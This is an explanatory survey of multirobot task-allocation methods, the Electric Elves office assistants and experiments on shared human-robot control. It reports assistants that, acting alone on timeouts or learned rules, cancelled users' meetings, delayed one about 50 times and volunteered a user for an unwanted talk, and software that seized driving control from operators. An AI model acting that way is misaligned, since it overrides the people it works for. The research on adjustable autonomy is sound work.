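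Dias and colleagues tried this with three robots and seven tasks, switching off one or two robots before or during the work. In the runs they show, the remaining robots finished the tasks of those switched off, and a robot restarted at the base rejoined the team and took on some of the tasks. But the team waited about 100 seconds before reassigning anything, because the robots could detect each other only by radio and a shorter wait would have meant more repeated work. A failed robot's tasks could also stay undone if only the OpTrader knew about every task and it had lost contact with the team before the failure.

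The researchers had turned off the handling of robot deaths during the message-loss tests. They expected that leaving it on would have produced even more duplicates under heavy message loss, because robots would have tried to make up for teammates that only seemed dead. A year later, the survey *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Dias, Zlot and colleagues, 2005) found no formal study of how quickly any method of coordinating robots responds to events.

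### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, did away with the auctioneer. In their method, CBBA, each robot builds a list of tasks called its bundle, and the robots settle conflicts by exchanging messages with whichever others are in range. For every task, a robot records the highest bid it knows of and who made it. It also records how recent its information about each teammate is, so that old news passed on by a third robot does not overwrite newer news. Two phases alternate:

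1. **Building.** The robot works out how much each task would add to its own total score, given the tasks already in its bundle. Among the tasks where that amount beats the highest bid it knows of, it adds the one worth most and bids that amount. It repeats this until its bundle is full or it has no winning bid left to make.
2. **Agreeing.** The robots exchange their records and update them. A robot that finds it has been outbid drops that task, along with every task it added to its bundle afterwards. Then it returns to building.

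In this invented example, each of three robots can take up to two tasks. A task is worth its full value if the robot does it first and half that if the robot does it second, because of the delay.

| Robot | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 9 |

At first, no robot knows the others' bids. A bids 10 on task 1, then 4 on task 2, which is half of 8. B bids 12 on task 1 and 3 on task 3. C bids 9 on task 3 and 3 on task 2.

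When they compare records, B has the highest bid on task 1, A on task 2 and C on task 3, so B drops task 3 and C drops task 2. A has lost task 1, so it drops both task 1 and task 2, even though its bid of 4 on task 2 was the highest. In the next building phase, A's bundle is empty, so task 2 would now come first and A bids 8 for it. No other robot can beat that, and after one more exchange the three agree that A does task 2, B does task 1 and C does task 3, for a total of 29.

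A gives up a task it was winning because its bid of 4 was out of date. That bid assumed that A would be busy with task 1 first. If it had stood, a robot bidding 5 could have taken a task that was by then worth 8 to A.

The guarantees require that having other tasks in its bundle never makes a task more valuable to a robot. Halving the value of the second task meets this condition. A score that subtracts a penalty for travel may not, because a robot already going to one site can visit the site next door with little extra travel. When the condition holds, CBBA needs at most as many rounds as the number of tasks multiplied by the largest number of radio hops between two robots, which is three here, and its total score is at least 50% of the best possible. CBBA reaches the same allocation as a central planner that always takes the best remaining pair, so it can fall short in the same way as BLE.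 If each robot can take only one task, the two robots with scores of 10, 9, 9 and 0 would again score 10 out of a possible 18.

Most displacement in CBBA happens before anyone starts work, when it takes only a few messages and wastes no effort. That is an advantage over seizing a task halfway through, but CBBA alone cannot replace a robot that breaks down after the team has agreed. The robot's winning bids stay in everyone's records until some other mechanism, such as a check for missed heartbeats, removes them. The robots also assume every bid is accurate, which later researchers exploited in attacks on the method.

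### Commitment against opportunism

How readily a team should move a task to a better-placed robot depends on how reliably it can compare the robots. Suppose two robots are following a moving target, one at 10 metres and the other at 12. Each estimates its distance once a second, with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 2 metres. The farther robot will look closer 24% of the time. If the robot with the lower estimate always gets the task, as in BLE, the task will change hands about 22 times a minute, even though the true distances stay the same.

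One remedy is to let a robot take over the task from its current holder only if it appears closer by some margin. With a margin of 5 metres, the task in this example changes hands less than once a minute, and the closer robot has it about 96% of the time instead of 76%. But when the situation really does change, a robot that is 4 metres closer will often have to wait.

Robot soccer teams typically reconsidered each player's role about ten times a second, so their designers ran into this problem early. Gerkey and Matarić's 2004 analysis describes one team that limited excessive swapping by requiring both robots to "want" to exchange roles.

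Leaving robots on their current tasks can also lower the team's total score. In the same analysis, MURDOCH's worst case, given that it leaves a healthy robot's task alone, is one third of the total that a planner with hindsight could achieve. That bound requires scores that behave like distances, which rules out extreme cases. Without that restriction, a team that never interrupts its members can lose almost all of the achievable total when one robot has a rare skill. Suppose A scores 1 on the first task and B scores 0.9, so A gets it. Then a second task arrives that only A can do, with a score of 100. The team ends up with 1, when it could have had 100.9 by giving the first task to B and the second to A.

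*Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation for Emergency Handling* (Østergård, Matarić and Sukhatme, 2001) compared two policies for robots that had to attend to emergencies as they arose. A committed robot stayed with the emergency it had chosen, while an opportunistic one switched when another looked better. Either kind could act alone or coordinate with its teammates so that they did not all go to the same place, which made four strategies. *Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Uncertain Environments* (Matarić, Sukhatme and Østergaard, 2003) tested four strategies on two versions of the task in a simulated grid and compared the trends with eight hours of experiments on physical robots. In the simulations, no strategy was best in every case, and the best one changed with the amount of noise.

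The tracking example shows one way this can happen. With accurate information, an opportunistic robot switches when there is something to gain. As its information becomes less accurate, more of its switches are responses to errors. Whether switching is worthwhile also depends on how much it disrupts the task. A robot watching a target loses little by handing it over, but one carrying a load may have to put it down. Gerkey and Matarić defended commitment in MURDOCH on similar grounds, arguing that it suits many tasks that involve physical state.

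In *Repeated Auctions for Robust Task Execution by a Robot Team* (Nanjanath and Gini, 2010), the team auctions all unfinished tasks again whenever a robot completes one. A robot that has met an obstacle can lose its later tasks to others that are making better progress, and the team doesn't need to diagnose what went wrong. A completion is also a sensible time to reassign tasks because at least one robot has just become free and would not have to abandon work in progress. But if the robot with the last task gets stuck, no further completion will start an auction, so the team also needs a timeout.

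### When thresholds do as well as markets

An auction may not be worth holding if the bids are poor enough. In *A Comparative Study of Market-Based and Threshold-Based Task Allocation*, Kalra and Martinoli (2006) compared auctions with a much simpler rule, in which each robot responds to any task that seems urgent or near enough and sends no messages. Their simulated robots moved around a square of 100 by 100 units that always contained 20 events. When a robot reached an event, another event appeared elsewhere. Each setting was tested in 100 trials of 100 steps.

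In the auction version, each free robot bid its distance to the nearest unassigned event, and the shortest distance won. Robots beyond a set distance could not win an event, since it was often quicker to wait for a nearby one to become free. In the threshold version, each robot headed for its nearest event if that was closer than the expected distance between robots. If it came very close to a teammate, it moved at random for a short time, because the two were probably heading for the same event.

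With perfect information, the auction teams always handled more events and travelled less, though they needed much more computing time. Kalra and Martinoli then added random errors to the robots' estimates of their positions. Both methods got worse, and once the standard deviation of the error passed about 8 units, they handled the same number of events. Errors in the positions of the events had almost the same effect. The auction teams still travelled less when there were at least as many robots as events. With fewer robots than events, almost every robot was always on its way to an event, and the two methods performed similarly.

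The figure of 8 units makes sense given the robots' spacing. If 20 robots are scattered at random over that area, each is on average about 11 units from its nearest neighbour. An auction helps by picking the closest of several nearby robots, which it cannot do reliably when position errors are nearly as large as the gaps between them. Thresholds are therefore better when errors are that large and when messages or computing must be kept low. An auction is better when bids are accurate enough to separate the candidates, or when reducing wasted travel matters more than reducing messages.

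A short radio range reduced performance much less. With 40 robots, a range of 10 to 15 units was enough for the best results, even though an average auction included only about 15 robots, because the robots competing for an event are usually close to it and so to each other. With no communication, each robot was the only bidder in its own auction, so the method became the threshold rule with some extra calculation.

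These results come from robots that never broke down and always moved exactly as intended, so they show how well each method allocates work but not how well it recovers from failures. *Effect of load on agent based algorithms for distributed task allocation* criticises comparisons of this kind for relying on single test problems with fixed settings. The crossover at 8 units is specific to this arena, but the reason for it should apply more widely.

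### Paying to leave, and running a second copy

If the holder of a task can leave it at a known price, taking the task away may be unnecessary. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, studied contracts that either side can cancel by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance. Suppose a robot expects a profit of 4 from its current task and 9 from a new one, but cannot do both. It leaves if the penalty is 3, because 9 − 3 is more than 4, but stays if the penalty is above 5. If finding a replacement costs the other party 2, a penalty of 3 leaves that party better off as well.

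Each side may wait for the other to cancel first, hoping to collect the penalty instead of paying it, so some contracts continue although both sides would gain from ending them. Sandholm and Lesser showed that contracts that allow cancellation for a penalty can still leave both sides better off than binding ones, and can make possible deals that neither side would accept if it could never leave.

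An exit penalty lets the holder of a task decide whether to give it up, and the holder often knows best what it would lose by stopping. The penalty does not help when a robot has died or has not noticed that it is stuck, so a timeout is still needed. Robot teams were slow to adopt the idea, and the 2005 survey by Dias and colleagues still listed breaking contracts with suitable penalties among the main challenges for market methods.

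Another approach is to place help near a task before anything goes wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2025) presents a market method for tasks with uncertain requirements, where the assigned robot may turn out to lack a skill it needs. The method values each robot's position partly by what its teammates can do, which draws robots with complementary skills towards these tasks. It addresses poor matches between robots and tasks rather than breakdowns, but it would shorten the journey for any robot that had to step in.

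In computing clusters, a simpler option is to leave the slow machine alone and start a second copy of its task elsewhere. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) describes a Google system that splits a large calculation into many small tasks and spreads them over a cluster. A few machines are always unusually slow. In one example, a faulty disk cut a machine's reading speed from 30 megabytes a second to 1. When the calculation is nearly finished, the system starts backup copies of all the tasks still running and accepts whichever copy of each finishes first. It does this without having to check whether the original is slow, stuck or about to finish.

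Dean and Ghemawat measured the gain from backup copies by sorting about a terabyte of data on roughly 1,800 machines. With backup copies, the job took 891 seconds. Without them, it took 1,283 seconds, 44% longer. In that run, all but five of the final tasks had finished after 960 seconds, and those five took another 300. The backup copies typically increased the computing work by no more than a few percent, because the system started them only near the end of the job. When Dean and Ghemawat deliberately killed 200 of 1,746 worker processes partway through, the system reran the lost work elsewhere and finished in 933 seconds, only 5% longer than normal.

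This works because an extra copy does no harm. Each copy reads the same input and writes to its own temporary file, and the system puts one finished file in place in a single step, so the result is the same as if the task had run once. If a task also changes something outside the system, its programmer has to make sure that repeating the change has no further effect. For example, setting a price to 50 dollars twice leaves the price at 50 dollars, but withdrawing 50 dollars twice takes 100 dollars from the account. Before an agent takes over a task like the withdrawal, it has to know that the first holder has stopped.

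## Office assistants that acted when their users did not answer, 2000 to 2005

In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California deployed Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that could make decisions in place of their users. Each member of a research group had an assistant named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reschedule a meeting when its user was running late, volunteer the user for a talk, order lunch, and post the user's location on a web page. It reached users through a dialog box on their workstations, a mobile phone or a Palm handheld computer, which could also carry a GPS receiver.

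Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday but might not see the question, and the other people invited could already be waiting in the meeting room. Friday had to choose how long to leave the decision with the user before making it itself.

*Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) is a retrospective on almost a dozen assistants that ran continuously for seven months. The fullest account of the system is *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), which describes heavy use by ten people from June to December 2000. The authors were also users, and two of them experienced the failures that led to a redesign.

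### Learned rules and a five-minute timeout

The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers. Whenever a problem arose with a meeting, it asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, which are sets of nested questions about the situation, such as where the user was and how many people were invited. One tree predicted what the user would choose, and the other predicted whether the user wanted to be asked.

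In *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (2000), Scerri, Tambe and colleagues tested decision trees with five users for two weeks and reported results for two of them. One assistant stopped making errors after ten meetings, and its user let it make every decision. The other kept making errors, apparently because its user chose a different remedy for each meeting, and was not allowed to decide anything on its own. The results were promising, but the sample was tiny, with 20 decisions from one user and 10 from the other.

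Problems appeared soon afterwards. When the second tree indicated that the user should decide, Friday asked and then waited without any limit. Colleagues went to the meeting room and waited for news that never came. The researchers therefore added a timeout: if the user did not answer within five minutes, Friday acted on its own prediction. Performance improved, but once the system was running around the clock, it produced four failures that Scerri and colleagues call dramatic:

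- Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the director of his division.
- Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- An assistant delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

Scerri and colleagues attribute the meeting with the director to learning alone, because the assistant had generalised too far from its training examples. They attribute the cancelled research meeting to the timeout, which forced the assistant to choose without a good basis. The unwanted presentation had both causes. The assistant had again generalised too far from a few examples, and it acted on the result because time ran out.

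The assistant made the 50 delays by correctly applying a rule it had learned, so neither cause explains them. Each five-minute delay may have been reasonable, but together they came to about four hours, and the rule left out the nuisance to everyone else. One long delay would have been better, but the assistant did not plan ahead.

The second tree was meant to pick out decisions that Friday should leave to its user. The timeout applied only to those decisions, so it made Friday act alone in the cases where it had learned not to. Better training examples would have reduced this flaw but not removed it.

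### The cost of asking and then acting

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single timeout with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps such as handing a decision to someone, gaining more time to make it, and taking it back. Two examples are "ask, wait five minutes, then decide" and "ask, delay the meeting by 15 minutes, keep waiting, then decide". The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

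Their model compares strategies using four quantities:

- **Decision quality** is the expected value of a decision by the user or by the agent. It takes in both the chance of a mistake and how much harm the mistake would do.
- **Response probability** describes how likely the user is to answer at each moment after the agent asks.
- **Wait cost** is the total loss to the team if the decision remains unmade until a given time. It never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline, after which no further harm can come from waiting.
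- **Buying time** is an action, such as postponing the meeting, that has a price of its own but moves the team back to an earlier and cheaper point on the wait-cost curve.

For an agent that asks at time 0 and decides for itself at time T if it has no reply, the expected utility is:

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is decision quality and W is wait cost. The integral covers every moment when the user might reply in time. A reply is worth the quality of the user's decision minus the wait cost up to that moment. The last term covers the case in which no reply comes, where the result is worth the quality of the agent's decision minus the wait cost for the whole wait.

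The agent should wait as long as the gain from one more minute exceeds the rise in wait cost over that minute, and the best T is the point at which the rise overtakes the gain. If both decision qualities stay constant, the gain is the chance that the user replies in that minute, given no reply so far, multiplied by how much better the user's decision would be than the agent's.

### An illustration: two users, one timeout

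In an invented example, the user's decision is worth 20 more than the agent's. At minute t, waiting reduces the value of a decision by 0.2t per minute, so the rate is 1 per minute after five minutes and 4 per minute after 20. The total reduction after t minutes is 0.1t². The chance that a user who has not yet replied will do so in the next minute stays constant, as Scerri and colleagues also assumed.

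If the user takes 5 minutes to reply on average, replies arrive at a rate of one fifth per minute, and waiting is worth 20 / 5 = 4 per minute. The loss from waiting reaches 4 per minute at minute 20, so the agent should decide then. If the average reply takes 60 minutes, waiting is worth 20 / 60, or about 0.33 per minute, and the loss passes that after 1 minute 40 seconds.

The table gives the expected gain over deciding at once without asking.

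| The agent decides after | Mean reply time 5 minutes | Mean reply time 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute 40 seconds | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 minutes | 11.3 | −0.8 |
| 20 minutes | 15.1 | −26.5 |
| Never | 15.0 | −700 |

A five-minute timeout gives up a quarter of the possible gain with the quick user, and with the slow user it is worse than not asking. The agent should wait less time for the slow user than for the quick one, because the extra minutes would rarely produce an answer.

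In the deployment, users took an average of about five minutes to answer a dialog box on their workstation and about an hour to answer on a Palm. They took about two days to say whether they wanted to give a research presentation. An assistant could therefore need very different timeouts for the same person within a day, and a good strategy had to change when the user left the office.

The difference in quality between the agent's decision and the user's matters as much as the reply time. Scerri and colleagues found that "ask, wait five minutes, then decide" did well in their model when Friday's decision would be about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's would be ten times better. They also suggested making actions reversible, so that the agent could decide and the user could undo the result. If reversibility cut the difference in the example from 20 to 5, the best wait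 for the quick user would fall from 20 minutes to 5.

### When the agent should never take the decision back

Scerri and colleagues proved three lemmas about which strategies are worth considering. Lemma 1 concerns an agent that has asked someone to make a decision and might wait indefinitely for an answer. Adding a final step in which the agent decides for itself improves the strategy if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected further loss from waiting exceeds the difference in quality between that person's decision and the agent's. The argument requires this expectation to be calculated given that no reply has come so far, a condition the printed formula omits.

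In the example, the expected further harm from waiting for the quick user is t + 5 at minute t. This passes 20 at minute 15, so the agent does better to take the decision back at any time after that than never to do so, and minute 20 is best. The advantage is small, because only about 2% of quick users still haven't answered by minute 20. With the slow user, the figure is 720 from the start, and an agent without a timeout does a great deal of harm.

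The lemma also implies that an agent that was right to ask should never take the decision back if the wait cost grows at a steady rate and the user is equally likely to reply in every minute. Suppose the user takes an hour to reply on average, and each minute of waiting is worth 0.33 and costs 0.2. After three hours of silence, those figures are unchanged, and the expected remaining wait is still an hour. The cost so far may be large, but the agent cannot recover it by acting. In this model, a long silence therefore justifies a takeover only if something gets worse as time passes, usually the cost per minute.

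This result depends on the user eventually answering. Scerri and colleagues note that an agent that asks by email may not know whether the user has read the message. If there is initially a 10% chance that the user never saw the question, continued silence makes that more likely, just as it made a stuck holder more likely in the example of the 12-minute newcomer. With the same steady cost of 0.2, waiting is worthwhile only while the chance that the user saw the question is above 60%. It falls below that after about 108 minutes, and the agent should then decide for itself.

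Once the deadline has passed, the wait cost stops growing, so by the formula an agent that has waited that long should keep waiting for the user's better decision. That makes sense only if a late answer is still useful. It may be when choosing next month's speaker, but not when everyone has already left the meeting.

### Buying time

Under Lemma 2, a delay is worthwhile if the expected saving in wait cost exceeds the cost of the delay itself. In the example, if the agent postpones the meeting by half an hour at the start, the wait cost is zero for the first 30 minutes and then grows as before. For a user who replies in a minute on average, this improves the expected result by only 0.2, because the answer would have come quickly anyway. The improvement is 13.7 for a user who takes 20 minutes, but only about 1 for a user who takes ten hours, because that answer will probably not come even with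 the extra time. If postponing costs the team 5, it is worthwhile only for the user who takes 20 minutes.

Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern when the harm from waiting grew exponentially. Gaining extra time helped most when the user was neither very likely nor very unlikely to reply soon.

Postponing a meeting is a milder step than cancelling it or announcing that the user will not come, and it leaves the main decision open. But it is still an action on the user's behalf, and it inconveniences the other participants. The assistant that made the 50 delays had in effect acted as if postponing inconvenienced no one.

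According to Lemma 3, any number of delays can be optimal, depending on the harm from waiting, the reply times and the quality of the decisions. Each further delay often causes more trouble, since people find the third postponement of a meeting more annoying than the first. It can also bring less benefit, because an earlier delay has already slowed the growth of the harm from waiting.

Scerri and colleagues tested how often long strategies would be useful elsewhere by generating random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers with different reply times and decision qualities. The best strategy handed over control more than once in 70% of cases, and it usually had fewer than eight steps. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the agent generally did best to leave the decision with the most capable party. When it grew fast, the agent did best to give that party a brief chance to answer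 and then decide itself. Longer sequences were useful mainly when the harm grew at a rate between these extremes.

### The planner that replaced the timeout

The new version of Friday chose its strategies with a Markov decision process. This model lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and the reward for each step. A standard algorithm then calculates the best action in every situation, taking later consequences into account. The model for each meeting had 2,800 situations, which combined details such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce whether the user would attend.

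Under one policy, Friday first asked its user. If the user did not answer, Friday waited, then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes if the user was still not on the way. The calculation assigned a large penalty to an unjustified cancellation, so Friday asked before cancelling. A fourth postponement of the same meeting carried an infinite penalty, which effectively banned it.

Friday asked its user most often when the penalty for postponing was moderate, because the right choice was then less clear. If the penalty was low, Friday could postpone without much risk of a serious mistake, and if it was very high, Friday could safely rule out postponing. The researchers had not seen this effect reported before.

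Scerri and colleagues also calculated their simpler mathematical model's predictions for six situations in which the user stayed in one place. The table compares the expected utility of four strategies with what the planner did. The user was an active participant in the small meeting and a passive participant in the large one.

| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once | Ask and wait | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide | Planner's strategy |
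|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | Postpone twice, ask, postpone, decide |
| Small, away from department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Small, at meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 | Ask, decide |
| Large, in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
| Large, away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | Postpone twice, ask, decide |
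| Large, at meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 | Ask, decide |

Waiting indefinitely was by far the worst strategy in every case. Its negative values, some around 10¹⁷ in size, are so large because the penalty for waiting was assumed to grow exponentially, and they are not measured losses. When a user was away before a large meeting, asking them was worth no more than deciding at once, because the reply would probably come too late.

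The researchers say the model matched the planner almost exactly, except for the initial postponements. That is a large exception, since the planner began by postponing twice in four of the six cases. The model did predict that the planner would use different strategies in different places and would normally end by deciding for itself.

Over the seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. The number per user ranged from fewer than 20 to more than 250. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled. For most users, Friday postponed at least half of the delayed meetings without being told to. Group members sent very few emails about delays, because the assistants passed on the news.

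None of the four failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Scerri and colleagues add that people began to use the system every day only after the planner replaced the decision trees. These results are good evidence that the new version was much better than the old one, but weaker evidence that the planner's choices were close to the best possible. The researchers concede that users' judgements of this were subjective, and several of the users had helped to build the system.

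Some users preferred to arrive a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy because their assistants monitored them and posted their location on the web.

### Limits set by the user

The planner's decisions depended on how accurately it estimated what users wanted and how soon they would reply. Users often knew these things better, but few could have expressed them as probabilities and rewards. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users state constraints. A user could forbid a situation, such as a meeting rescheduled to lunchtime, or forbid an action in certain situations. For example, someone who always answered when in the office at the time of a meeting could forbid Friday to do anything except ask in that situation. Users could also require an action or a situation.

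These constraints took priority over expected utility. The planner also ruled out any action that had any chance of leading to a forbidden situation, working backwards through all earlier steps. If a ban conflicted with a requirement, the ban took priority, and the assistant could notify the user. Scerri and colleagues proved that a policy that passes this backward check has zero probability of breaking a ban.

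ALLIANCE's motivation formula had no term for permission, but in this system a user could withhold permission no matter how strongly the calculation favoured a takeover. However, a user who insisted on being asked and then did not answer would leave colleagues waiting, as in the first version.

The researchers had ten constraints after combining those of all their users. Together, these ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the version they tested and cut planning time by 28%. No single user was able or willing to write all ten, and even the full set left a great many possible strategies, so the planner was still needed.

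The proof also depends on the assistant knowing what situation it is in. Friday had to use limited signs to infer where people were. An assistant that relied on computer activity, for example, could mistake a user reading on paper for an absent one. A rule that Friday must ask whenever its user is in the office gives no protection if Friday wrongly believes the user is out. The mistake would also give Friday less reason to wait for an answer, because it plans for slower replies from people who are away.

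### Choosing a speaker by auction

The group chose the speaker for its research meetings by auction. Each assistant could bid on its user's behalf, indicating whether the user was able and willing to give the talk. Another agent decided when to stop waiting for bids and choose a speaker, unless the human team leader chose first. Seven auctions each drew four to nine bids from a pool of nine users. The agent chose the speaker in five auctions, and a person chose in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

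A simple rule was enough for this decision because the cost of waiting and the pattern of incoming bids were much the same every time. Scerri and colleagues replaced the planner with three lines of code for "ask, then decide" and ran them on the records of three auctions. The planner had closed these auctions with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left. The simple rule would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

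An auction like this could also give users a reason not to answer. Suppose a user would rather not prepare a talk but does not want colleagues to see a refusal. If the assistant treats volunteering someone by mistake as a serious error, it is unlikely to put forward a user who has not replied. The user could then avoid the talk by ignoring the question.

Such caution would guard against another case like Tambe's unwanted presentation, but it would also let users avoid being volunteered by ignoring the question. The mathematical model treats reply time as a fact about the user and the situation that the agent can estimate and plan around. It does not account for a user who knows the assistant's rule and decides whether to reply with that rule in mind. The assistant cannot distinguish a person who ignores the question on purpose from one who has not seen it. Treating silence as consent would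 remove the reward for ignoring the question, but it would also volunteer people who had missed it.

### Many agents and few people

The model covers one decision at a time, but Scerri and colleagues recognised that a person who receives many questions is less likely to answer any of them promptly. In the example with the quick user, if so many agents ask the same person that the average reply takes 50 minutes instead of 5, the best time to wait falls from 20 minutes to 2. As more agents consult the same person, each has less reason to wait for an answer, and the person makes a smaller share of the decisions.

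In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (2004), Scerri, Sycara and Tambe applied the approach to many uncrewed aircraft working with a few people. They represented each coordination decision as a separate role so the system could identify which ones might benefit from human input. A small program carried each of these decisions around the group, following a planned strategy, until it got an answer from a person or made the decision itself. The aim was to give people responsibility for the most important decisions without letting slow replies delay the aircraft.

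## Experiments with people and robots sharing control, 2006 to 2026

Much of the evidence on Electric Elves came from developers who used it every day. Experiments on robots that share work with a person are better controlled but far shorter. They compare several ways of dividing control over the same task, and a trial seldom lasts more than about 15 minutes.

### Choosing who makes the next attempt

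In 2006, Sellner, Heger and colleagues compared four ways of running a team of three robots that built a square frame from beams and connectors (*Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*). One robot braced a connector, another inserted the beam, and a third carried the cameras that both relied on. The robots worked without an operator, with an operator who helped only on request, with an operator who could also step in at any time, or entirely by remote control.

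The researchers had hoped to recruit newcomers as operators, but after 14 hours of training the newcomers were still three times slower than experts. Two project members served as operators instead and did 48 runs each, and the robots did 24 runs alone. In each run, the team built one side of the frame.

With remote control, a side took between 729 and 911 seconds on average, depending on the operator. Every arrangement in which the robots did some of the work took between 437 and 492 seconds. The robots alone succeeded in 75% of runs, and the operators succeeded in 96% with remote control. The mixed arrangements generally fell between the two. Operators rated their workload in the mixed arrangements at about half that of remote control.

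These times leave out failed runs, which favors the robots working alone. If a failed run takes as long as a successful one and the team then starts again, the robots would need 438 / 0.75 = 584 seconds for each finished side, and the operators with remote control would need between 759 and 949. The robots would still be faster, as long as a failure breaks nothing.

To decide who should make the next attempt at a task, the system compared how long the job would take if the robot tried next and if the operator did. For the robot, with a chance p of success:

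expected time = p × (time if it succeeds) + (1 − p) × (time if it fails + expected time from then on)

In a hypothetical example, a robot takes 40 seconds if it succeeds and 90 if it fails, and the operator always succeeds in 70. If the robot has a 60% chance of success and the operator finishes the job after a failure, letting the robot try first takes 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (90 + 70) = 88 seconds on average, so the system should ask the operator at once. If the robot's chance of success is 80%, the average is 64 seconds, so the robot should try first.

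An attempt also counted as a failure if it ran past a time limit. The limit was that person's or robot's average time plus a margin based on how much their times varied. L-ALLIANCE used a similar limit for robots. Sellner and colleagues needed one for people because their operators rarely, if ever, gave up control voluntarily, and the limit was the system's main way of requesting it back.

The records used for these decisions were biased towards whoever took over last. Suppose an operator works on a task for 90 seconds before running out of time, and the robot then finishes it in 10 seconds. The system records a failure for the operator and a 10-second success for the robot, which makes it more likely to choose the robot next time. Operators also could not easily refuse a task. If one tried to hand it back, the system would repeat its calculation, probably reach the same answer and return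 the task.

One operator was slower on average when free to step in than when helping only on request, though the difference was not statistically significant. This operator may have intervened when the robots would have been quicker. The other found it frustrating to help on request. Both operators watched throughout when free to step in, but did another job with their screens off when helping on request. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of more authority from the effect of more attention.

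Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, also found that a mixed team could nearly match both the speed of robots alone and the reliability of remote control. Heger and Singh also co-wrote Sellner's paper, and the two studies used similar three-robot teams, so the results do not independently confirm each other.

### Conflict for control

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested software that took control without asking. Their operators could drive a wheeled robot with a joypad or click on a destination and let it drive itself. The software compared the robot's speed with an "expert" standard, which was the speed a route planner would choose if there were no unexpected obstacles and no sensor noise. The error e was the expert's speed minus the robot's speed towards the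 goal. To ignore brief dips, the software used a running average E:

E(t) = 0.06 × e(t) + 0.94 × E(t − 1)

In the first version, control passed to the other party whenever E exceeded 0.07 metres per second, whether the operator or the software was driving. Limits on the robot's acceleration kept e at or below 0.1. The rule works like a timeout that gets shorter as the robot's error grows. If a robot that has been matching the expert suddenly stops, E passes the threshold on the 20th update. A steady error of 0.08 takes 34 updates, and one of 0.06 never triggers a switch.

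The researchers chose the two numbers by replaying earlier trials in which only the operators could switch, and looking for the values that best reproduced the operators' choices. But the software switched far too often in a pilot test. The new version graded errors as small, medium or large, and switched only if the error was large and the robot was not reversing, since a driver who reverses is probably getting out of a tight spot. In the published gradings, "large" begins to outweigh "medium" at about 0.074 metres per second. That is very close to the old threshold, so the exception for reversing was probably the more important change.

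Chiou and colleagues tested the new version in a simulated arena with 16 people and in a real building with 12. In the arena, artificial sensor noise hampered the robot's own driving in one area, and a puzzle distracted the operator in another. In the building, operators searched offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals representing victims. The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire, with higher scores meaning more work.

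| Setting | Who could switch control | Mean time (s) | Workload | Switches per trial | Of these, by the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Operator only | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Simulated | Software only | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Simulated | Both | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Real | Nobody (joypad throughout) | 366.3 | 38.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Real | Operator only | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 | 0 |
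| Real | Both | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1 | 3.4 |

In the simulation, people finished fastest when both they and the software could switch. But the operator-only figures came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the gain. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and none for four of the 16 people, so it is hard to attribute the 44-second saving to its interventions. It may have helped more as a backup, since most participants said informally that they trusted it to take over if necessary, which could have let them neglect the robot and concentrate on the puzzle.

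In the building, each person tried all three arrangements in a varied order, which makes the comparison fairer. People were fastest when only they could switch, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with using the joypad throughout.

The operators' accounts help explain why the software did not improve on this. Some drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others had to manoeuvre through a narrow gap beside a box that was missing from the map. The software measured a loss of progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operators, who had not finished, switched back. Chiou and colleagues call this "conflict for control". Many operators said they generally trusted the software, but that it was intrusive at times and kept them from driving freely.

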